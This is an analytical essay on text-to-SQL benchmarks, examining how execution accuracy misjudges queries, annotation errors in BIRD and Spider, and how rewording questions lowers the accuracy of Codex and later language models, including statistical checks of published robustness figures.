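$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{Q}_i(D) = Q_i(D)]$$

Benchmarks differ in what they accept as the same result. According to *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), the official test for BIRD, a benchmark with large databases, checks only whether the predicted and reference queries return the same set of rows. A query can therefore pass even if it repeats a row or returns the rows in a different order.

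### Right rows from the wrong query

The two queries for the largest state return the same row unless two states tie for first place, in which case the top query returns one of them and the bottom query returns both. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines two queries as semantically equivalent if they give the same result on every database with the given schema. No procedure can decide this for every pair of queries, and execution accuracy checks only a single database.

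A wrong query can pass the execution accuracy check by luck. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a query leaves out the condition that an employee earns more than 50,000, but passes because everyone it selects from the test data happens to earn more than that. Sparse data makes this worse, because many wrong queries return nothing and so match any gold query that also returns nothing. Execution accuracy can also reject a correct query, for example because it returns its columns in a different order.

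Klopfenstein and colleagues measured how often generated queries pass without being equivalent to the gold query. Their program looks for a small database on which the two queries return different results. Suppose one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`. The program turns both into logical constraints, adds the constraint that their results differ, and runs a solver, which finds that a table with a single row, `id = 2`, separates them. The search starts with one row per table and goes up to five. When it finds a database, the program runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

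They applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points according to their results table, though their introduction gives a slightly different range. The system that had ranked first dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%, and to 57.8% when they also tested it on the databases found for the other systems. Queries that the program could not analyse still counted as correct, so it may have missed some differences. The problem also affects newer models. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, the harder successor to Spider, 57 of GPT-5's queries passed the ordinary test, but the program found databases on which eight of these gave different results from the gold query.

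These drops overstate how many wrong queries were counted as correct. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the top system's separated queries by hand. The generated query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in the remaining 64%. If the sample is typical, wrong queries that happened to return the right result added only about 3.5 points to that system's score.

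### Errors in the gold queries

One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a protein. The database marks normal levels as `-` or `+-`, and the gold query filters with `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so `OR '+-'` has no effect, and patients marked `+-` count as abnormal. The correct query happens to return the same birthday on BIRD's data, so it passes. For 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed the test but differed from the gold query. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the gold query faulty in 31 of these, the question ambiguous in three, and the systems wrong in two.

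*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit. An AI agent examined each question and gold query, running test queries as needed, and human experts checked everything it flagged. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from a version of Spider 2.0. These errors include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background information that BIRD supplies, so the percentages don't measure how often gold queries return a wrong answer. When the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 41 needed a change to the SQL. In six cases they also altered the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by chance.

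They then ran 16 systems on the sample before and after correction. One rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On several questions the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, so this system's correct queries had been marked wrong. Another system fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had made the same mistake as the annotator and been marked correct. Hou, Pei and colleagues (*NL2SQLBench*, 2026) also found wrong gold queries in BIRD and recommend comparing each answer with several acceptable queries instead of one.

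In a robustness test, faulty gold queries mainly hide losses in accuracy. If a share $g$ of the gold queries is wrong and the parser never matches them, its measured accuracy is $(1-g)$ times its true accuracy both before and after rewording, so the measured loss is also $(1-g)$ times the true loss. With $g$ at 40%, a true loss of 20 points is measured as 12. Questions whose meaning changed during rewording have the opposite effect, because they add apparent losses that are not the parser's errors.

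These error rates should not be applied to GeoQuery, which is much simpler and was cleaned up by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues. Errors are more of a concern in Scholar, because users checked only the output of its SQL, and a wrong query can return plausible rows. An expert who is already checking perturbed questions against their gold queries could look for such errors at the same time.

### Three accuracies on ten questions

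Zhuo and colleagues report three versions of execution accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of original questions the parser gets right, and perturbation accuracy is the share of perturbed questions it gets right. Robust accuracy is also the share of perturbed questions it gets right, but counts only those whose originals it got right. The definitions come from *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, which used exact match instead of execution accuracy.

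The table shows two imaginary parsers answering ten invented questions, before and after rewording.

| Original | Reworded | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is the capital of texas | which city is the capital of texas | right → right | right → right |
| how many people live in utah | what is the population of utah | right → right | right → wrong |
| how long is the ohio river | what is the length of the ohio river | right → right | wrong → wrong |
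| what states border iowa | which states share a border with iowa | right → right | wrong → wrong |
| what is the area of alaska | how large is the area of alaska | right → wrong | wrong → wrong |
| what rivers run through ohio | name the rivers that run through ohio | right → right | wrong → wrong |
| what is the largest city in kansas | which city in kansas is the largest | right → right | wrong → wrong |
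| how many states are there | what is the number of states | right → wrong | wrong → wrong |
| what is the longest river | which river is longer than all others | wrong → right | wrong → wrong |
| which state has the most cities | in which state are there the most cities | wrong → wrong | wrong → wrong |

Parser A gets eight of the ten original questions right, for a standard accuracy of 80%. It gets seven of the ten reworded questions right, for a perturbation accuracy of 70%. Of the eight questions it got right in their original form, it also gets six right when they are reworded, so its robust accuracy is 75%.

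Parser B also loses ten points, falling from 20% to 10%, but its robust accuracy is 50% because it loses half of its correct answers. A parser with low standard accuracy has few points to lose, so a small drop can make it look robust. This matters for Scholar, where zero-shot Codex has a standard accuracy of about 12%.

Robust accuracy is also flawed because it scores the parsers on different sets of questions. Parser B's 50% is based on two questions and parser A's 75% on eight. A weak parser's correct answers probably come from the easiest questions, which may also be the easiest to answer correctly again.

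Both studies' verbal descriptions of robust accuracy don't match their formula. They describe it as capturing the questions that a parser gets right before perturbation and wrong afterwards, but the formula gives the share that it still gets right, so a higher figure is better. Robust accuracy also doesn't match the studies' definition of an adversarial example, which only requires the parser to fail on the perturbed question. By that definition, nine of the ten reworded questions are adversarial examples for parser B, although it had already failed on eight of the originals.

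### The lowest possible perturbation accuracy

The three measures constrain one another. Let $s$, $p$ and $r$ be standard, perturbation and robust accuracy, and let $u$ be the share of initially wrong questions that the perturbation puts right. With $N$ questions, the parser gets $sN$ originals right, and $r \cdot sN$ of these survive. It gets $(1-s)N$ originals wrong, and $u(1-s)N$ of these become right. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives

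$$p = s\,r + (1-s)\,u$$

For parser A, this is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Since $u$ cannot be negative,

$$p \geq s\,r$$

Every surviving question is a perturbed question that the parser gets right, so the number of surviving questions can't exceed the number of perturbed questions it gets right. This bound holds whenever the tester runs one parser on one set of originals and on one perturbed version of each. It also holds for averages over several perturbation methods, as long as every method starts from the same originals.

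Rearranging the bound gives $r \le p/s$, which is useful when a study doesn't report robust accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, report only $s$ and $p$ for their zero-shot tests.

On Scholar, rewriting the questions lowered zero-shot Codex's accuracy from 12.21% to 5.22%. The drop is only seven percentage points, but $r$ can be at most 43%, so Codex failed on at least 57% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

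### Checking the published figures

For the few-shot tests, Zhuo and colleagues publish all three measures, with $p$ and $r$ averaged over the seven perturbation methods. On GeoQuery, in percent, they compare with the bound as follows:

| Examples in prompt | $s$ | $r$ | $s \cdot r$ | $p$ | Is $p \geq s \cdot r$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.48 | 75.67 | 50.3 | 53.4 | yes |
| 10 | 74.37 | 77.28 | 57.5 | 56.8 | no |
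| 20 | 79.67 | 78.74 | 62.7 | 60.4 | no |
| 30 | 81.87 | 80.44 | 65.9 | 62.6 | no |
| 40 | 83.52 | 82.07 | 68.5 | 64.4 | no |
| 50 | 84.62 | 83.22 | 70.4 | 66.6 | no |

With 50 examples, a standard accuracy of 84.62% means that Codex answered 154 of the 182 original questions correctly. A robust accuracy of 83.22% means that, on average, about 128 of those answers remained correct after perturbation. But a perturbation accuracy of 66.58% means that only about 121 answers were correct in total, which is fewer than the 128 that remained correct. Rounding cannot explain a gap this large, so the reported averages cannot all follow the stated definitions on one matched set of questions. The tables do not show which of the three figures is wrong, so any conclusion that combines them is unreliable.

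The bound holds for all three few-shot settings on Scholar. In a later comparison of ways to choose the examples, also on Scholar, it fails for the method that ranks them by descending perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model), where $s \cdot r$ is 16.5% and $p$ is 7.5%. The bound also fails in about a quarter of the 2021 study's 54 combinations of perturbation, benchmark and parser. However, that study sometimes kept several versions of one question, and the bound then applies only if each original counts once for every version.

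The accuracies can also be checked against the number of test questions, since an accuracy on 315 questions must be a whole number divided by 315. Scholar's standard accuracy with five examples is 23.08%, but 72 correct answers out of 315 would give 22.86% and 73 would give 23.17%. The reported figure does match 42 out of 182, the size of GeoQuery's test set. Of Scholar's 16 standard and perturbation accuracies with three and five examples, 14 fit a total of 182. Only two fit 315, and both are 14.29%, which fits either total. With ten examples, all eight Scholar figures fit 315. None of its eight zero-shot figures fits either total. GeoQuery also has an impossible value. Its standard accuracy with ten examples is 74.37%, which falls between 135 and 136 correct answers out of 182.

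Zhuo and colleagues' comparison of selection methods includes a random selection that they describe as a separate run. On GeoQuery, its standard accuracy is 74.18%, ten points below the 84.62% in the table above, yet its average perturbation accuracy is, oddly, the same 66.58%. On Scholar, too, the standard accuracy differs while the perturbation average is identical to two decimals.

### How much could be chance

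Even correct figures are uncertain when they come from 182 questions. Zero-shot Codex got 104 of GeoQuery's originals right, or 57.1%. If the test questions were a random sample of those that users might ask, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.571 \times 0.429}{182}} \approx 0.037$$

and a 95% interval would run about seven points either way. That is the uncertainty of a single accuracy. A comparison before and after perturbation can be more precise, because it uses the same questions twice, and only those whose outcome changed carry information about the difference.

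McNemar's test compares $b$, the number of questions that went from right to wrong, with $c$, the number that went from wrong to right. If the perturbation made no difference on balance, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The exact form of the test calculates the probability that $b + c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes.

Typos lowered Codex's count from 104 to 98, so six more questions went wrong than improved ($b - c = 6$). If six went wrong and none improved, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If seven went wrong and one improved, the probability is 0.070. With sixteen and ten, it is 0.33. The loss is therefore significant only if no question improved, and Zhuo and colleagues publish only the totals, which don't show whether any did.

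Rewriting the questions lowered the number Codex answered correctly from 104 to 58. The evidence for a real loss would be weakest if Codex failed on all 104 questions it had previously answered correctly and got 58 of the other 78 right. Even then, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. If Codex answered some of the same questions correctly both times, which is more plausible, chance is an even less likely explanation.

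Between these two cases, whether the result is significant depends on how many questions improve. The GeoQuery averages with five examples imply that perturbation corrected about 9% of the questions Codex had first got wrong. At that rate, about seven of the 78 questions it first got wrong in the zero-shot test would become correct. For a significant result, at least 18 questions would then have to change from right to wrong, a net loss of 11 questions, or six percentage points.

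The test assumes that questions are independent, but many GeoQuery questions share a query template. A parser that fails on one of them may well fail on the others, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The test also does not capture the variation from randomly choosing examples for a few-shot prompt. Trying seven perturbation methods raises the chance of a false positive. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.007. By that standard, the six-question loss from typos would not be significant even if no question had improved.

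## What the perturbations cost Codex

Zhuo and colleagues first ran all seven perturbations zero-shot. The table gives execution accuracies in percent and, for GeoQuery, the number of correct answers.

| Questions | GeoQuery | Right out of 182 | Loss in points | Scholar | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.14 | 104 | | 12.21 | |
| Typos | 53.85 | 98 | 3.29 | 11.35 | 0.86 |
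| Random deletion | 50.55 | 92 | 6.59 | 10.52 | 1.69 |
| Substitution | 42.31 | 77 | 14.83 | 8.40 | 3.81 |
| Insertion | 38.46 | 70 | 18.68 | 8.31 | 3.90 |
| Random swap | 37.36 | 68 | 19.78 | 8.31 | 3.90 |
| Distraction | 35.71 | 65 | 21.43 | 7.88 | 4.33 |
| Rewriting | 31.87 | 58 | 25.27 | 5.22 | 6.99 |

Every perturbation lowered accuracy on both GeoQuery and Scholar. The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, apart from a tie between insertion and swap. The losses on Scholar look small only because Codex's accuracy there was already low. Substitution, insertion, swap and distraction differ by at most about half a point on Scholar, or fewer than two of its 315 questions.

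### Whole sentences against single words

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that Codex is more vulnerable to sentence-level perturbations than to word-level ones, and the averages support this. On GeoQuery, the two sentence-level methods lowered performance by 23.4 points on average, compared with 12.6 for the five word-level methods. But much of that gap is due to the small drops from typos and deletion, and without them the word-level average is 17.8.

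The individual methods are harder to tell apart than the averages suggest. Codex got 65 questions right with the distraction and 68 after a random swap. Even if those three were the only questions on which the results differed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the difference can't be significant. Distraction and insertion are five questions apart, and that difference can't be significant either, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.06.

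The evidence is stronger for rewriting, which left Codex with ten fewer correct answers than random swap did. That difference is statistically significant only if Codex answered at most 20 questions correctly in one version but not the other. Zhuo and colleagues do not publish answers to individual questions, so this can't be checked. However, they ran the same comparison in eleven settings, covering both benchmarks and every number of prompt examples, and rewriting gave the lowest accuracy in all of them. Distraction lowered accuracy more than every word-level method in nine settings, but insertion did more damage in the other two, GeoQuery with 40 examples and Scholar with ten.

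The eleven settings presumably reuse the same rewritten questions, so they are weaker evidence than eleven separate experiments. They show that QuillBot's versions of these particular questions are hard for Codex whatever the prompt contains, but they show less about rewriting in general.

It is also unclear what the methods within each level have in common. At the sentence level, distraction leaves the question intact and adds fifteen words of filler, while rewriting may replace nearly everything. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* had reported that sentence-level changes hurt trained parsers more than word-level ones, but its two sentence-level methods were reordering and translation into another language and back. Neither appended anything, so that result does not cover distractions. Reordering is also similar to the random word swap that the Codex study counts as a word-level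 change.

The perturbations also differ in how much they change the question. All the word-level methods altered or moved two words per question. Substituting six words might reduce Codex's performance as much as a rewrite, and a test comparing levels of perturbation would have to vary the number of words to find out. The figures show only that Codex's performance fell most when QuillBot rewrote the question, and rather little with typos and deletions.

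### Why typos and deletions did so little

The small effect of typos surprised Zhuo and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues had found typos to be among the most effective word-level attacks on language models. That finding depends heavily on the model. BERT, the oldest model Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 32.0% on questions with typos and 42–46% on three kinds of word replacement. But typos were the mildest word-level attack on T5 and on DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, as they were on Codex. T5 scored 67.9% on questions with typos, and DeBERTa scored 74.9%.

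The typos also fell on different words. Wang and colleagues used TextBugger to find the most important words in a sentence and misspell them. In the Missouri question the typos are in filler words, and the similarity filter probably favoured typos in such harmless places throughout. The 3.3-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the loss when users misspell the names of states and rivers.

Expert selection probably also explains why Codex's net loss from deletion was only 12 of its 104 correct answers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this result to the method often removing articles such as "the" and "a", but purely random deletion would also often remove a word that the query needs. Nearly every set of 20 candidates included one that dropped only filler words, and an expert looking for the best candidate would choose it. The test set may therefore contain few deletions like those a truly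 random procedure would produce.

They also note that the result agrees with *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, but that study deliberately deleted a single function word (such as "the" or "of"), so a mild effect was to be expected.

Filtering can help less with random swap because every candidate has two words in the wrong place. In the 2021 study, crowdworkers rejected 39% of the reordered questions because the meaning had changed or was unclear, compared with 18% of those translated back and forth. The experts in the Codex study apparently rejected none, so some of the 19.8 points lost to swaps may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

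### What examples in the prompt change

Zhuo and colleagues then added example pairs in their original wording. The results for GeoQuery are:

| Questions | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.14 | 66.48 | 74.37 | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.52 | 84.62 |
| Typos | 53.85 | 63.19 | 71.98 | 78.02 | 81.32 | 81.30 | 82.42 |
| Random deletion | 50.55 | 59.34 | 64.29 | 71.43 | 71.98 | 70.33 | 75.27 |
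| Substitution | 42.31 | 54.40 | 56.04 | 60.44 | 63.19 | 65.93 | 67.03 |
| Insertion | 38.46 | 51.65 | 54.95 | 55.49 | 57.69 | 58.79 | 61.02 |
| Random swap | 37.36 | 52.20 | 52.75 | 54.87 | 59.34 | 60.99 | 63.14 |
| Distraction | 35.71 | 48.35 | 49.77 | 53.30 | 54.20 | 59.34 | 59.89 |
| Rewriting | 31.87 | 44.51 | 47.80 | 49.45 | 50.55 | 54.23 | 57.27 |

Examples helped with every kind of question. Standard accuracy rose by 27.5 points, and a third of that gain came from the first five examples. This is a strong result because, under the query split of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, none of the 50 examples could share a query template with the test question.

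Accuracy on the rewritten questions rose almost as much, by 25.4 points. With 50 examples, Codex answered 57.3% of them correctly, practically the same as its score on the original questions with no examples, so it needed about 50 examples to make up for QuillBot's rewording.

Small differences between neighbouring columns mean little, because each column seems to come from a single random draw of examples. Another run with 50 examples gave a standard accuracy ten points lower.

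### More points lost, a larger share kept

Whether the examples made Codex more robust depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. The next table compares typos and rewriting on GeoQuery. The share kept is accuracy on rewritten questions divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Examples in prompt | Loss from typos (points) | Loss from rewriting (points) | Share kept after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
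| 0 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 56% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 26.6 | 64% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 30.2 | 62% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 62% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 29.3 | 65% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 27.4 | 68% |

The loss from typos stays small throughout. The loss from rewriting is slightly larger with 50 examples than with none, yet the share that Codex kept also went up, from 56% to 68%. Both can be true because the loss in points depends on how much there was to lose. If $s$ is standard accuracy, $p$ is perturbation accuracy and $k = p/s$ is the share kept, then

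$$s - p = s\,(1 - k)$$

The perturbations made Codex lose 46 of its 104 correct answers with no examples in the prompt, and about 50 of 154 with 50 examples. Between the two settings, $s$ grew by 48% and the share lost, $1-k$, shrank by 27%, so their product rose by about 8%.

The share of standard accuracy that Codex kept on rewritten questions rose almost entirely with the first five examples. From five to 30 examples, standard accuracy gained 15.4 points and accuracy on rewritten questions only 6.0, so the share fell and the loss in points peaked. After 30 examples the loss shrank a little, and at 50 the share was 68%, compared with 67% at five.

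The other methods follow roughly the same pattern. As the number of examples rose from zero to 50, the loss in points grew for every method except typos, while the share of accuracy Codex kept rose for all seven. The loss from insertion grew the most, from 18.7 points to 23.6. With examples to follow, Codex may have more often turned an inserted word such as "urban" into an extra condition that the gold query lacks, but this is a guess because Zhuo and colleagues do not print the queries.

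They conclude that more examples improve robustness, mainly because their average robust accuracy rises from 75.7% with five examples to 83.2% with 50. As noted earlier, most of those averages conflict with the other two measures. Averaged over the seven methods, the share kept falls from 80.3% with five examples to 78.7% with 50. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the share kept when both are measured on the same questions, so it could not have risen steadily to 83.2% if the published accuracies are right. The evidence that examples beyond the first few make Codex more robust on GeoQuery is therefore weak.

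Zhuo and colleagues also observe that the gap between standard and perturbation accuracy widens up to 20 examples and then levels off. Standard accuracy and average perturbation accuracy both rose at every step, so neither was traded for the other. They nevertheless liken the pattern to the trade-off in adversarial training, where a gain in robustness can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The examples are clearly worth including when running such a parser, because they raise accuracy on reworded questions too. But testing only on the original wording can underestimate the error rate on reworded questions. With 50 examples, the error rate is about 15% on the original wording and 43% on QuillBot's versions.

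### Scholar with three, five and ten examples

The results for Scholar stop at ten examples:

| Questions | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.21 | 14.29 | 23.08 | 40.32 |
| Typos | 11.35 | 10.57 | 20.33 | 34.29 |
| Random deletion | 10.52 | 12.09 | 25.27 | 31.43 |
| Substitution | 8.40 | 9.34 | 18.13 | 26.03 |
| Insertion | 8.31 | 8.24 | 14.29 | 20.63 |
| Random swap | 8.31 | 6.04 | 17.03 | 25.08 |
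| Distraction | 7.88 | 4.40 | 10.44 | 21.90 |
| Rewriting | 5.22 | 3.30 | 8.43 | 18.10 |

Giving Codex ten examples more than tripled its standard accuracy compared with zero-shot. The loss from rewriting the questions also tripled, from 7.0 to 22.2 percentage points, so Codex kept about the same share of its accuracy on the rewritten questions (43% zero-shot and 45% with ten examples). With ten examples, it answered 127 of the 315 original questions correctly and 57 of the rewritten ones. This is better evidence that rewriting hurts Codex than the 7.0-point loss, because Codex had few correct answers to lose in the zero-shot setting.

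The results in the three- and five-example columns are erratic. With three examples, accuracy on five of the seven perturbations was lower than with none, although standard accuracy was higher. With five examples, deleting two words apparently raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Most of the figures in these two columns are consistent with a test set of 182 questions, so they may not be comparable with the columns on either side.

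Zhuo and colleagues say that on GeoQuery, Codex sometimes did worse with typos than with deletions, and they attribute this to variance. Their table shows this on Scholar, with three and five examples, but never on GeoQuery. Variance is a reasonable explanation, but it applies equally to other differences of the same size, including some that they treat as meaningful.

### Two explanations and one test

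Zhuo and colleagues offer two explanations for the zero-shot losses: Codex had not yet learned anything about the two domains, and QuillBot, which learned from human paraphrases, introduces complex phrasing.

They tested the first explanation, ignorance of the domain, by adding examples. If it were the main cause, a few dozen examples should have reduced the losses considerably. On GeoQuery, the average loss over the seven methods fell from 15.7 points to 13.1 with five examples, then rose to 18.0 with 50. The average share kept went from 73% to 80% and then to 79%. On Scholar, it fell from 70% with no examples to 63% with ten. The first few examples may therefore have helped on GeoQuery, but the explanation has little other support.

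The test also can't separate knowledge of a domain from knowledge of a benchmark's query conventions, since each example pair supplies both. Rajkumar and colleagues speculated that an earlier Codex did well on GeoQuery without examples because it happened to write queries for "largest" and "smallest" the way GeoQuery does, which differs from Spider. If Codex mainly learns such conventions from the examples, accuracy on original and rewritten questions should rise together and the gap should stay about the same, which is close to what happened on GeoQuery. Adding the same number of examples from an unrelated database would show how much of the gain is unrelated to geography.

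No experiment in the study tests the explanation about complex phrasing. Zhuo and colleagues base it on a comparison with Wang and colleagues, whose models did worst on human-written examples that had features such as negation, reasoning about numbers, or pronouns that refer back to something. Zhuo and colleagues say that QuillBot also introduces such features, but they do not count them. The only rewritten question they print, about Missouri, contains none of the three. They later measure how varied the vocabulary is in the prompt examples, but not in the rewritten test questions.

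The results of Chang and colleagues suggest a different cause. When a paraphrase kept the words that refer to columns and values, Codex still correctly answered 87.1% of the questions it had got right before paraphrasing. When the paraphrase only implied the column, that share fell to 60.9%. Yet their example of an implied column, "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33", is shorter and plainer than the original question, which asked to "show the name" of those teachers. On that evidence, Codex does worse when a question loses the words that match the schema, which can happen as easily in simple sentences as in complicated ones.

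This can't fully explain the loss on GeoQuery, though. Zero-shot, Codex kept at most 56% of its correct answers after the questions were rewritten, less than in any of the nine categories that Chang and colleagues tested. The benchmarks differ, but the Codex study also checked its rewritten questions less strictly. Part of the loss probably comes from questions whose gold query was no longer correct after rewriting.

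The capital letters that QuillBot introduced may also have contributed to the loss. The prompt examples came from GeoQuery's own questions, which appear to be in lower case throughout, so adding more of them would never show Codex how to handle a capitalised name. This would be consistent with a loss that doesn't shrink as examples are added. Converting the rewritten questions to lower case and running them again would test this in an afternoon, but the test would now have to use a different model.

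### One model and one prompt format

All these figures come from one model. Zhuo and colleagues did not test the same questions on GPT-3 or any other model trained mainly on prose, so their results can't show whether training on code makes a parser more or less sensitive to wording.

The Codex experiments also used a single prompt format, and formats can matter more than perturbations. *Battle of the Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, on the same 182 GeoQuery questions. Without examples, its accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 15.4% depending on how the prompt presented the schema, and a prompt with one example pair raised it to 42.3%. GPT-3.5 did worst when the prompt included three sample rows per table, the number that had worked best for Codex, because it often failed to return valid SQL. This 39-point range is larger than any accuracy loss in the Codex study. A perturbation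 might reduce Codex's accuracy by more or less under a different format, but these experiments did not test that.

The two benchmarks are small, each covers one database, and both use SQL. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on SQL and call for tests with other datasets and other kinds of logical form. Chang and colleagues tested Codex on many databases, and its accuracy fell there too, from a much higher starting point than on zero-shot GeoQuery. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that rewording lowers Codex's accuracy on more than geography and academic papers. The effect on calendar commands or programs in other formal languages remains an open question.

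## How later models fare

Since Codex, researchers have tested many newer models on reworded questions, mostly from Spider and BIRD instead of GeoQuery and Scholar. They reworded the questions differently, so their figures are not directly comparable with Codex's. The newer models still lose a good deal of accuracy on Spider but hardly any on BIRD, and the reason for that difference affects how much to trust the Codex results.

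### Questions written back from the query

In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh and colleagues worked backwards from the answers. (NL2SQL is another name for text-to-SQL, and SQL2NL is the reverse.) They took 1,000 of Spider's development questions and gave a model the schema and the gold query for each, but not the question itself. The model wrote ten different questions for that query, then translated each of them back into SQL. The accuracies are in percent:

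| Model | Original | Reworded | Loss in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 66.9 | 10.2 | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 68% |

Codex lost 12.2 points on Dr.Spider's reworded questions when every question counts equally, the same drop as GPT-4o-mini. The identical figures are a coincidence, since the two sets of paraphrases came from different processes, but these results give little sign that newer models had solved the problem.

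The 405-billion-parameter Llama is almost six times the size of the 70-billion one and lost just as much. The 8-billion one lost twice as much, which Safarzadeh and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. But each model wrote the questions it was tested on, so the 20.4-point loss may come from writing unclear questions as well as misreading clear ones. Testing the small model on the largest one's questions would separate the two effects.

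Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell more on questions whose gold query sorts its rows with ORDER BY. On those 222 questions, it fell from 74.8% to 46.8%, compared with a fall from 77.8% to 72.5% on the other 774. The ORDER BY questions therefore account for about 60% of the loss, though they make up only 22% of the total.

Some of the reworded questions omit information that the gold query needs. One original question asks how many countries each continent has and specifies that the answer should include the continent's id, its name and the count. The model reworded this as "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?", which doesn't indicate that the answer should include the id. Safarzadeh and colleagues present the two questions as equivalent in meaning. Another original asks for the maker of the earliest car and the year, and all five rewordings they print omit the year.

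The main check on meaning was the Sentence-BERT score, and anything above 0.6 counted as reliable. Over 98% of the questions passed. The earliest-car example scored 0.53 and would have failed.

Rewording a question from its query can also improve it. One Spider question refers to "stations" with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000, although the database lists stadiums. All five printed rewordings use "stadiums".

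### Asking again in other words

A user whose question fails can try another wording. To see how much that would help, Safarzadeh and colleagues used a measure called pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question are correct, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts is correct is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With seven correct attempts out of ten, for instance, the chance is 70% for one attempt and 93% for two. Averaged over Spider's questions, GPT-4o-mini's results were:

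| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, repeated | 76.0 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| A new wording each time | 67.1 | 76.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

Five or ten new wordings did better than the same number of tries with the original wording. This is of limited use in practice because the user has no gold query and can't tell which answer is right.

The bottom row also gives a minimum for how often wording decides whether the model answers correctly. Let $f$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in all ten wordings and $m$ the share it gets right in some but not all. Then $f + m$ is 84.6%. The average over single wordings is 67.1%, and $m$ is smallest if each mixed question has only one successful wording, so that $f + 0.1m$ is 67.1%. Subtracting gives $0.9m = 17.5\%$, so GPT-4o-mini gets at least about 19% of Spider's questions right in some wordings but not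 in others.

### Different SQL for the same question

*SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in any of these rewording studies, but it measures how a model structures its query rather than how accurate the query is. It parses the SQL into an abstract syntax tree, which records the operations and how they fit together. It then removes differences that don't matter, such as spacing, table aliases and the order of conditions joined by AND. Two queries have the same structure if they are identical after this clean-up.

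They took 200 Spider questions, had a language model paraphrase them and checked the paraphrases by hand. For each wording they generated ten queries and noted the most frequent structure. They did the same after listing the tables or columns of the schema in a different order. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one variant changed the most frequent structure:

| Model | Paraphrased question | Reordered schema |
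|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.5% | 6.5% |

Zhou and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they report identical figures for the two models in every column of both tests. That looks like a copying error, so the table omits both models.

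A query's structure can change without making its answer wrong. A model wrote `COUNT(Singer_ID)` for "Show all countries and the number of singers in each country" but `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, for "How many singers are from each country?" Every singer has an ID, so both queries return the same numbers. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy on the paraphrases, so the 90% for GPT-5-mini could accompany a large loss of accuracy or none.

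Some of the changes must also be due to chance. Even with a fixed wording, GPT-5-mini's most frequent structure covers only 65% of its queries on average, so a second batch of ten could easily have a different most frequent structure. Zhou and colleagues did not run a second batch as a control. Gemini 3 Pro's stability is uncertain for another reason. It averages 0.845 distinct structures per question, which is possible only because a question counts as zero when none of its ten queries could be parsed. Zhou and colleagues' rules for such questions do not cover the comparison across wordings.

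They do give accuracies for samples of 100 questions from two benchmarks that consist of altered questions or databases. GPT-5-mini scored 12.2% on Dr.Spider and 22.9% on Spider-Syn, which replaces words in Spider's questions with synonyms, compared with 74.1% on Spider itself. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely cause of the low scores than the rewording. Codex averaged about 61% on both Dr.Spider's reworded questions and its altered databases, and a much newer model is unlikely to be five times worse. GPT-5-mini also scored only 14.5% on ordinary BIRD questions.

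### Have the models seen the questions before?

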